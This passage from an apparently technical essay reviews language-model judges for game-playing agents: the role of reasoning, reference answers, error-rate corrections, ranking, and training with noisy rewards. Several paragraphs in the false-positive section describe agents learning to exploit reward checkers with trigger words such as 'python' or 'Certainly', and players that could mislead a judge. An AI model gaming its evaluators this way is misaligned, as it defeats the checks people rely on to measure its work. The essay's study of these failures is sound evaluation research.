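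Reasoning also doesn't seem to have hidden GPT-5.6's doubt. The judges had to state the probability that their verdict was right, and the study measured the average gap between these probabilities and how often the verdicts were right. GPT-5.6's gap was 0.075 with reasoning off and 0.038 with it on, but the figure for reasoning on comes from JudgeBench and LLMBar alone, while the other includes two more tests. A stated probability is also different from the token probabilities that Wang and colleagues measured. After reasoning, a model can settle on "70%" and write that number with a token probability near 1. Reasoning doesn't guarantee good estimates, since Claude Opus 5.5 had a gap of 0.087 with thinking on.

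### A reference answer instead of reasoning

Each JudgeBench question comes with two responses, one correct and one wrong. A judge given the correct answer only has to check which response matches it. *To Jev or Not to Jev* used this to help decision models, which are judges that return probabilities without writing any text. GPT-5.6, with reasoning on, wrote one short reference answer per question, and the decision model then judged whether each response agreed with it.

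This closed most of the gap. Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, and the much weaker Kev-4B's rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. Eleven of the fourteen decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The study didn't test GPT-5.6 with the reference but without reasoning, so we don't know how much the reference would have helped it.

The method has another model reason once about each question, then reuses the result to judge every response. This saves the most money when many responses answer the same question. On PPE, which has sixteen responses per question, one reference answer and sixteen calls to Jev cost about half a cent. GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost about eight cents to judge the same sixteen responses and was only slightly more accurate (91.2% against 90.8%).

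A reference answer is much less useful when a question has many good answers. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether responses obey precise instructions, Kev-4B picked the best of four responses 28% of the time with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist of criteria and 25% expected from guessing. The judge must also be able to use the reference. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, a reference raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on maths and coding from 77% to 86% but did not help the smallest model, which stayed at about 50%.

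### What makes a verdict benefit from reasoning

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that these results are mixed because reasoning helps when the judge has to check steps, adds little when the better answer is obvious, and does harm when it introduces irrelevant considerations. They compared Qwen3 models of three sizes, with and without trained reasoning, on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The gains from reasoning were largest in maths and coding. In safety and general knowledge, the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy.

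The judge without trained reasoning still wrote a short explanation before its verdict, so the comparison is between long trained reasoning and brief prompted chain-of-thought. It doesn't show what happens when a judge answers with no reasoning.

They illustrate each part of the explanation with a case. In the first, the correct answer depended on counting how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of the numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes an extra factor because it is 7 × 7:

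⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8

Response B missed the extra factor. The judge with the short explanation preferred B anyway because B's explanations were more detailed. The judge with trained reasoning did the calculation, got 8 and chose A.

In the second case, one response attributed the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both judges chose the first, so the longer reasoning used more computation without changing the verdict.

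The third case was a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The judge with the short explanation chose the right response. The judge with trained reasoning criticised that response on several side issues, such as how well it explained the choice of frequency, and chose the other one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mistake to reasoning about irrelevant matters. But the judge also settled on the wrong option as the answer to the question, so it may not have known the medical facts, which more reasoning wouldn't have supplied. The other judge gave a poor reason for its correct choice, praising the response for being more detailed.

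Other evidence from the same study suggests that reasoning does a little harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a small router program to choose, for each pair, between an ordinary Llama model and a similar model trained to reason. The ordinary model was right 67.3% of the time and the reasoning model 79.9%. The router reached 80.9% and used about 30% fewer tokens than reasoning every time. The ordinary model must therefore have judged some pairs correctly that the reasoning model got wrong, but the two were different models, so the longer reasoning may not be the only cause. The Qwen3 models couldn't make this choice themselves, because when asked whether they needed to reason about a pair, they answered yes more than 99% of the time.

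There is better evidence that judges shift their criteria than that they use irrelevant ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* attributes much of the judges' inconsistency to applying different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. When the judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair, contradictions fell by 16.1%. A judge that reasons afresh about each pair has more freedom to change its standard than one that follows a fixed rubric.

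The part about checking steps fits trained reasoning well, accounting for the large gains on JudgeBench, on PPE and in the maths and coding category of RewardBench. It does not fit brief prompted explanations in that category. When Llama-3.1-8B scored single responses to the maths and coding problems, it was right 70.2% of the time with chain-of-thought and 81.9% without it, using the mean. The other two small judges also did worse with chain-of-thought on these problems, by 10 and 16 points.

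The difference probably comes from what the judge writes. A short explanation can comment on a solution without checking it, as the judge did when it praised the more detailed count of sevens. Trained reasoning is long enough to redo the calculation. But even a brief explanation helped small models rank two responses on maths and coding, so length isn't the only thing that matters.

Wang and colleagues point out that an explanation written after the verdict justifies only that verdict, not the alternatives. They suggest having the judge write a separate explanation for each possible verdict, but they didn't test this. For a goal in a game, the judge would write one explanation for yes and one for no, which might help a person decide which verdict to check.

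### Which goals in a game resemble these cases

None of these judges read a record of play, so applying their results to game-playing agents is an inference. Goals that involve counting or order look most like the problems where reasoning helps. Judging "roast two ingredients in the oven" is similar to counting factors of 7, where the mistake was also a miscount, and judging "move north, then move south" depends on the order of two events.

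The reasoning lines in LMA3's prompt are short, but they name events and step numbers instead of giving a general impression, so they may work more like a calculation than the brief explanations in the studies of text judges do. LMA3's original model had no trained reasoning, so the large gains from trained reasoning are relevant to how a newer model could perform in its place. On agent trajectories, too, trained reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash more than prompted chain-of-thought did.

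"Open the fridge" is more like the question about Mars. The game's reply settles it, and reasoning would mostly add cost.

"Tidy up the kitchen" resembles the safety category, because the difficulty is knowing the standard. A sentence in the prompt that defines "tidy" would probably help more than reasoning. Without one, reasoning could also hide how doubtful the verdict is. Suppose 60% of the judge's possible lines of reasoning accept a closed fridge and a stored knife as tidy, and lead to a yes with 95% probability. The other 40% object to the open drawer and lead to a yes with 5% probability. Over all of them, the probability of a yes is

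0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

A judge that writes out one line of reasoning for accepting the goal would instead give a probability of 95%. If LMA3 stored only goals with a probability of at least 80%, it would reject this goal at 59% but store it at 95%.

A list of an episode's main events could work like a reference answer. The model could write the list once, with details such as which foods the player cooked, how and when, and then judge every goal against it. In CookingWorld, a program could produce the list from the game's own facts, which would avoid the risk of the model misreading the episode. The list should help with goals that involve counts or sequences, but not with a goal that uses a word like "tidy", because a list of events doesn't define what counts as tidy.

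Taking the mean doesn't work for step numbers. If a judge gives steps 53 and 55 equal probability for the second roasting, the mean is 54, when the player was frying the carrot. A system that reads the probabilities would have to take the most likely step and use the spread only as a sign that the timing is uncertain.

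## What error rates mean for scores and training, and how to check a judge

A judge's error rates don't show how far to trust a single verdict, because that also depends on how often the agent succeeds. On its 100 human-labelled trajectories, LMA3's judge had a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.91 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.09. If the agent achieves a share *π* of its goals, the share of success verdicts that are right is

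precision = TPR × *π* / (TPR × *π* + FPR × (1 − *π*))

| Goals really achieved | Goals judged achieved | Success verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 54.9% | 93% |
| 20% | 25.4% | 72% |
| 5% | 13.1% | 35% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 9% |

The labelled sample had 56% successes, so about 93% of the judge's success verdicts on it were right. If the agent achieves only 5% of its goals, most of the same judge's success verdicts are wrong. Out of 1,000 goals, it approves about 46 of the 50 successes and about 86 of the 950 failures.

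A yes from this judge multiplies the odds that the agent achieved the goal by 0.91/0.09, or about ten. A yes is therefore more reliable for goals in an LMA3 episode that were already likely to have been achieved. If most of the relabeller's descriptions are true, most of the approved ones will be too. The agent has often never reached the main goal before, so a yes on it is much more doubtful.

### Correcting a measured success rate

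The judge also distorts the agent's success rate. The measured rate *m* includes both the successes it recognises and the failures it approves:

*m* = TPR × *π* + FPR × (1 − *π*)

Solving for the true rate gives

*π* = (*m* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With LMA3's error rates, a measured 30% becomes 0.21/0.82, or about 26%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which Lee and colleagues recommend for language-model judges. Without the correction, LMA3's judge would overstate success rates below 50%, understate those above 50%, and shrink the difference between two agents to 82% of its true size. The formula gives a negative result when the measured rate is below 9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to a model that detects similarities between reviewers' comments, replaces negative results with zero.

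The corrected rate needs a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates themselves. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's distribution for large, independent samples. Suppose there are *n* verdicts to correct, and the error rates come from *n*₁ labelled successes and *n*₀ labelled failures. With *J* = TPR − FPR, the variance is approximately

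Var(*π̂*) ≈ [*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *π*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁ + (1 − *π*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*₀] / *J*²

If a judge calls 300 of 1,000 attempts successes, and its error rates are estimated from LMA3's 56 labelled successes and 44 labelled failures, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 17% to 34%. Most of that uncertainty comes from having so few labelled failures. Labelling 400 failures instead of 44 would narrow the interval from 9 points either side to 5, while collecting more verdicts, however many, would narrow it only to 8. Lee and colleagues propose a method for dividing a labelling budget between successes and failures.

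The formula treats the verdicts as independent, but LMA3's judge gives up to fifteen verdicts on one episode, and one misread line can affect several of them. A *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result, can allow for this. The study of AI reviewers resampled whole papers rather than single comparisons, and redrew the error rates each time. The equivalent for a game would be resampling whole episodes.

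### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same across agents and goals, but they often don't. In the comparison of reasoning formats on web tasks, the judge recognised a smaller share of failures when the agent was stronger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards for language models, describes a more extreme case, in which one model recognised 68% of wrong answers from a weak answer generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

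Suppose two agents each achieve 40% of their goals, and the judge recognises 91% of both agents' successes. It approves 9% of the first agent's failures, which look like random play, but 30% of the second agent's, which come close to success. The measured success rates are 42% and 54%. If a researcher corrects both with the first agent's error rates, they become 40% and 55%, which widens the measured gap even though the agents' true success rates are equal.

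Fiedler (2026) found a real example among judges of exam answers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions, one judge's *J* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce an apparently confident result in favour of the worse model. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. A small labelled sample gives a wide interval, so an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the error rates are the same.

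Another method, PPI++, avoids sharing error rates by using human labels for each agent:

*π̂* = *h* + *λ*(*m* − *m*₀)

Here *h* is the success rate that people find in a labelled sample, *m*₀ is the judge's rate on the same sample, *m* is its rate on all the other episodes, and *λ* is a weight chosen to reduce variance. If people count 24% successes in the sample, the judge counts 29% there and 30% elsewhere, and *λ* is 1, the estimate is 25%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method remained fairly accurate when error rates differed between models, but it needs labels for every new agent.

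The error rates can also change with the goals. A judge that is nearly perfect on "open the fridge" may approve half the failures on "tidy up the kitchen". If an agent like LMA3 moves on to vaguer goals as it learns, error rates measured early in training won't apply later.

### Ranking agents

Wang and colleagues, in the MobileJudgeBench study of phone agents, tested which measures of a judge's quality predict how well it ranks agents. They counted each pairing of a model with a benchmark as an agent, so four models and six benchmarks gave 24 agents. They ranked these agents by success rate, first as judged by people and then as judged by each of 30 judges. They then correlated each quality measure with how closely the judges' rankings matched the human ranking.

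F1 was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.90, closely followed by accuracy (0.89) and balanced accuracy (0.87). The correlation for recall was 0.74, and for precision it was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.30. Individual judges show how a ranking can be good even if precision is low:

| What the judge receives | Model | Precision | Recall | Correlation with human ranking | Average error in success rate |
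|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and up to 48 screenshots | Gemini 3 Flash | 87.6% | 96.3% | 0.97 | 6.4 points |
| All screenshots, with the actions marked on them | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.3% | 98.2% | 0.92 | 17.3 points |
| Screenshots, checked against a list of subgoals | GPT-5-mini | 92.3% | 63.8% | 0.90 | 15.9 points |
| Actions and screen contents as text | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.1% | 66.9% | 0.69 | 14.8 points |

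The Qwen judge had the lowest precision of all 30 but ranked the agents well. This is possible because the measured rate is *m* = FPR + *J* × *π*. If the error rates are the same for every agent, a better agent gets a higher measured rate as long as *J* is positive, so a lenient judge inflates every score without changing the order. The ranking suffers when the judge is more lenient with some agents than with others, or when *J* is so small that the differences in measured rate are hard to distinguish from chance.

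The human-judged success rates of these 24 agents ranged from 14% to 89%, which made many of them easy to rank. Comparing two versions of one game-playing agent would be harder, because a few percentage points of bias could decide which version scored higher.

### Selecting data and training agents

Precision matters more when a judge's verdicts determine which trajectories an agent learns from, because the agent learns to imitate any failure the judge wrongly approves. Wrongly rejecting a success removes one example from the training set, which more play can replace. Lù and colleagues therefore made precision their main measure in AgentRewardBench.

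If 5% of 1,000 trajectories are successes, LMA3's judge would select about 46 successes and 86 failures. A stricter judge with a true positive rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.01 would select 25 successes and about 10 failures. The stricter judge is better for choosing examples to imitate, even though its *J* is only 0.49 and it would give noisier comparisons between agents.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect on training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on the easy tasks of AndroidWorld, with rewards from either the benchmark's rules or one of three language-model judges. In GRPO, the agent attempts each task several times (eight in this study) and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. The researchers then evaluated the trained agents using the benchmark's rules.

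| Source of the reward | Accuracy of the reward | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all tasks | Final success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's rules | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents, but the rules had an advantage because they were used for both training and evaluation. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7% and Qwen's was 80.2%. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better at its best point, but the two agents were tied at the end of training. The reported computing time corresponds to a single training run for each reward, so this is only weak evidence that precision matters more.

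LMA3 is more like data selection than like GRPO, because a single approval is enough to store an action sequence, and later rejections don't undo a mistaken approval. Suppose the agent fails at the same goal in ten episodes, and the judge has an independent 9% chance of wrongly approving each one. The chance of at least one false approval is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%.

### Whether false positives do more harm

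The most direct evidence from games comes from *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They gave an agent correct rewards for reaching subgoals, then either removed some of these or added small false rewards at other locations. The false rewards hurt more. But the comparison may have been uneven, because one condition removed rewards from a given percentage of subgoals while the other added false rewards over the same percentage of the map. A map has many more locations than subgoals, so the agent could encounter far more false rewards than missing ones.

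Huang and colleagues also trained agents with rewards based on the similarity between an instruction and the agent's behaviour. In Crafter, Minigrid and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, these agents did worse than agents rewarded only for finding something new. In Montezuma's Revenge, the similarity reward even encouraged falling off cliffs. The researchers got better results in Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid, but mixed ones in Crafter, with a stricter reward:

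reward = max(1 − *f*, 0) if the similarity score passes a high threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here *f* is how often the system has recently judged the instruction to be fulfilled. Under this rule, the agent would get little reward for a goal like "tidy up the kitchen" if the judge approved it in almost every episode.

For random errors, theory suggests a smaller difference. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO training of a language model that gives good or bad answers. If *p* is the probability of a bad answer, *η* the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards, then *p* changes at the rate

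d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

The agent improves if *J* is positive, gets worse if it is negative, and doesn't change systematically if it is zero. False positives and false negatives reduce *J* equally, because GRPO compares rewards within a group. If every bad answer had the same chance of a false reward, the false rewards would raise the group's average and partly cancel out. This cancellation doesn't happen in a method that keeps every approved example.

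In Gupta and Joshi's experiments on programming tasks, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives. Models trained with *J* = 0.3 scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for models trained without errors.

The difference can be much larger when the agent can learn to trigger a false positive. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by adding errors to the rewards for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The initial false positive rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage, since a rare error can become common once the agent learns to cause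 it.

Not all systematic false positives spread like this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied programming tests that checked too little and so accepted some wrong programs. Training mostly didn't make these errors more common, and they report that the errors inflated the reward without lowering accuracy on new problems. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives. A game judge's false approvals may also come mostly from a few vague goals.

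LMA3's agent can repeat an action sequence that misled the judge. The game is deterministic and the judge runs at temperature 0, so similar records are likely to get the same wrong verdict. The judge's errors are therefore less likely to average out than random noise. A language-model player could also exploit the judge through its written account of the game, which LMA3's agent can't do.

### Checking verdicts against the game and against people

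A researcher can measure a game judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with the game's state. For LMA3, the checks for the 69 hand-coded goals could produce thousands of labels without human work. However, these labels would mostly concern concrete goals, and a judge's error rate on "slice the yellow potato" is little help in estimating its error rate on "prepare a healthy meal".

People have to label whether the vaguer goals were achieved, ideally without seeing the judge's verdict first. At least two people should label each goal, because how often they disagree shows how clearly the goal defines success. In MobileJudgeBench, annotators agreed on only 88.4% of paired judgements, even though the phone tasks were fairly specific. If people agree much less often on whether a kitchen is tidy, it would be better to define "tidy" than to look for a more accurate judge.

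When successes are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to estimate the true positive rate. A researcher can instead sample the judge's yes and no verdicts separately, then weight the results. Suppose the judge approves 1,310 of 10,000 goals, and people check 200 approvals and 200 rejections. They find 70 successes among the approvals and one among the rejections. This implies about 459 successes among all the approvals and 43 among all the rejections, so the true positive rate is about 91%. But finding just one more success among the sampled rejections would lower that estimate to 84%, so most of the remaining labels should go to rejected goals.

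Programs that check whether an agent succeeded can also be wrong. AndroidWorld's rules agreed with people on only 94.6% of the trajectories in MobileJudgeBench. When a judge and a program disagree about a game, a person should look at the record before counting the disagreement as the judge's error.

### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge with access to the environment can do some of this checking itself. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that begins after a computer-use agent has finished. The system first looks at the application and its files, then lists the task's requirements. It checks each requirement by looking at the screen or by using code to read files, databases and settings, and marks it as met, unmet or unknown.

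VeriCUA can use the agent's closing message to decide where to look, but not as proof that the agent met a requirement. To count a requirement as met, it needs a direct observation of something that persists, such as the saved contents of a file. It needs two separate observations to decide that a requirement is unmet. VeriCUA judges the task a success if all the mandatory requirements are met and a failure if any is unmet. Otherwise, it abstains.

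The main comparison used Gemini 3 Flash for every system. The ordinary judge saw only the recorded observations, and another system wrote a program to check each task. Abstentions counted as failures.

| Environment | Ordinary judge: FPR | TPR | Generated program: FPR | TPR | VeriCUA: FPR | TPR | Tasks VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 69.7% | 16.9% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 87.9% | 82% |
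| OSWorld | 27.9% | 75.0% | 25.9% | 78.1% | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 60.0% | 21.7% | 72.5% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 70% |

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA halved the ordinary judge's false positive rate and also recognised more successes, so it wasn't just stricter. It was right on 95.1% of the tasks it decided, and on 90.5% of all tasks when abstentions counted as failures. On OSWorld, it recognised slightly fewer successes than the ordinary judge. Part of its advantage may come from reading the same files and databases that the benchmarks' programs use to produce the correct labels.

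Letting a judge abstain is useful when selecting training data, because the agent can skip the doubtful trajectories, but it biases success rates. Counting abstentions as failures understates the agent's performance, while leaving them out can overstate or understate it, depending on which tasks are hard to check. A report should therefore give the number of abstentions separately.

In *AJ-Bench*, published in April 2026, Shi, Wang and colleagues tested the same idea on 516 trajectories involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, then let the judge inspect it with tools. For web research, the judge could search the web.

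| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools improved both judges by about 13 points. With tools, DeepSeek did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro did without them, but GPT-5-mini still did worse than Gemini. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentations but only 2 on one type of database, so the benefit depends on how much the original record leaves out.

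More reasoning helped the judges less than tools did. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek stayed at 77.1 when reasoning was turned on. Some task categories had only a few dozen trajectories, so differences this small may be due to chance. The scores still fit the explanation that reasoning can't supply a fact the judge hasn't seen.

CookingWorld would suit such a judge, which could replay an episode to any step and check the game engine's state to see whether the drawer was open or where the knife was. For "tidy up the kitchen", the judge would still have to decide which of those facts matter. It would also need the full record of play for goals that depend on earlier events, such as "use the oven for the second time".

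### Lessons from building a verifier

Rosset and colleagues started with a judge whose agreement with people was little better than chance. They changed its prompts and code over 32 experiments, comparing each version with human labels, until Cohen's kappa reached about 0.7. Better lists of criteria accounted for roughly half the improvement.

Their first lesson is to make the criteria specific and independent. If one mistake causes an agent to miss several overlapping criteria, the judge counts that mistake more than once. Some criteria should also be conditional. If a task allows a substitute when the first choice is unavailable, the judge shouldn't require both.

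They also score the agent's execution separately from the result. An agent might do everything right and fail because a website blocks it, or reach the goal in an unexpected way. This leads to a distinction between avoidable and unavoidable obstacles. For LMA3, only the result should determine whether to store a sequence. But if the agent replays the right actions in a kitchen where another subgoal has already used up the potato, a separate execution score would help explain the failure.

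The last lesson is to examine the whole trajectory without putting everything into one prompt. Their judge rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then examines the most relevant screenshots. It scores the criteria once from the written record and again with the screenshots, because differences between the two scores can reveal false claims. In a long text game, a judge could similarly collect the steps that mention an oven before deciding whether the player roasted two ingredients.

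Developing a judge against human labels can make it look better than it is. Rosset and colleagues' judge had a false positive rate of 1% on the 140 trajectories they used during development. On another 106, labelled by outside annotators, the rate was 8%, and the judge missed 31% of the successes. It still agreed with these annotators (a kappa of 0.58) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.53 to 0.57). A game judge also needs testing on episodes that nobody has used to adjust its prompt.

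### A test of reasoning in a game judge

A test of how reasoning affects a game judge should keep the logs, goals and model the same and change only the answer format. CookingWorld is a suitable setting because code can supply many of the correct answers. The model should be one whose trained reasoning can be turned off, such as GPT-5.6, which makes three conditions possible:

| Condition | What the judge writes | Trained reasoning |
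|---|---|---|
| Answer only | verdict and step | off |
| Chain-of-thought | reasoning, then verdict and step | off |
| Trained reasoning | verdict and step | on |

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of prompted reasoning. LMA3's two published prompts could be used almost as they are, but the researcher should first correct a line of reasoning that misdates an event, because the error appears in only one of them. Each call should contain one goal, so that reasoning about other goals can't affect the verdict. A second round could put several goals in each call, as LMA3 does.

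The logs should include random play, replayed sequences and games played by a language model, with any commentary by the model removed. Some logs should last hundreds of steps. The goals should cover single events, categories, counts, sequences and final states, with results reported separately for each type. The 69 hand-coded goals are a good start, but longer ones such as "roast two ingredients in the oven" would need new checks. Two people should label a smaller set of vague goals.

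The agent should have failed at half the goals, and many of these failures should be near misses. The researcher can create near misses by changing a successful action sequence and rerunning it. For example, the player could roast only one ingredient, fry a potato instead of an apple, or try to slice something without a knife. The game would then produce a genuine record that differs from the successful one in only a few lines.

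The main results should be the true positive and false positive rates in each format. Because both formats judge the same goals, the researcher can also count how many errors reasoning corrects and how many it introduces. If reasoning corrected the verdict on 4% of the failures and made it wrong on 2%, about 1,200 failures would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somewhat more would be needed if many came from the same episodes. Judging 1,200 failures and as many successes in both formats would take 4,800 calls, which would have cost about $38 at LMA3's average price per call. Recording the probability the judge gives to "yes" would also show whether reasoning improves the judge or only shifts its threshold.

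The researcher should score the step numbers separately. For the goals that both formats correctly approve, the first score should report how often each format gives the exact step, an earlier one or a later one. Comparing the formats on the same goals prevents one from looking more accurate just because it approves only the easy ones. The second score should be the share of all achieved goals for which the judge returns both a yes and the right step. LMA3 needs a stored sequence of actions to achieve its goal, so the code can also replay the actions up to the judge's step and check whether they do.

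Finally, the researcher could train LMA3 agents with each version of the judge while keeping the relabeller and goal generator unchanged, which the original ablation didn't do. The researcher should use code to evaluate the trained agents and have people check samples of the judge's verdicts at the start and end of training, since Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates at both points. Five runs with each version would cost about $2,400 at 2023 prices.
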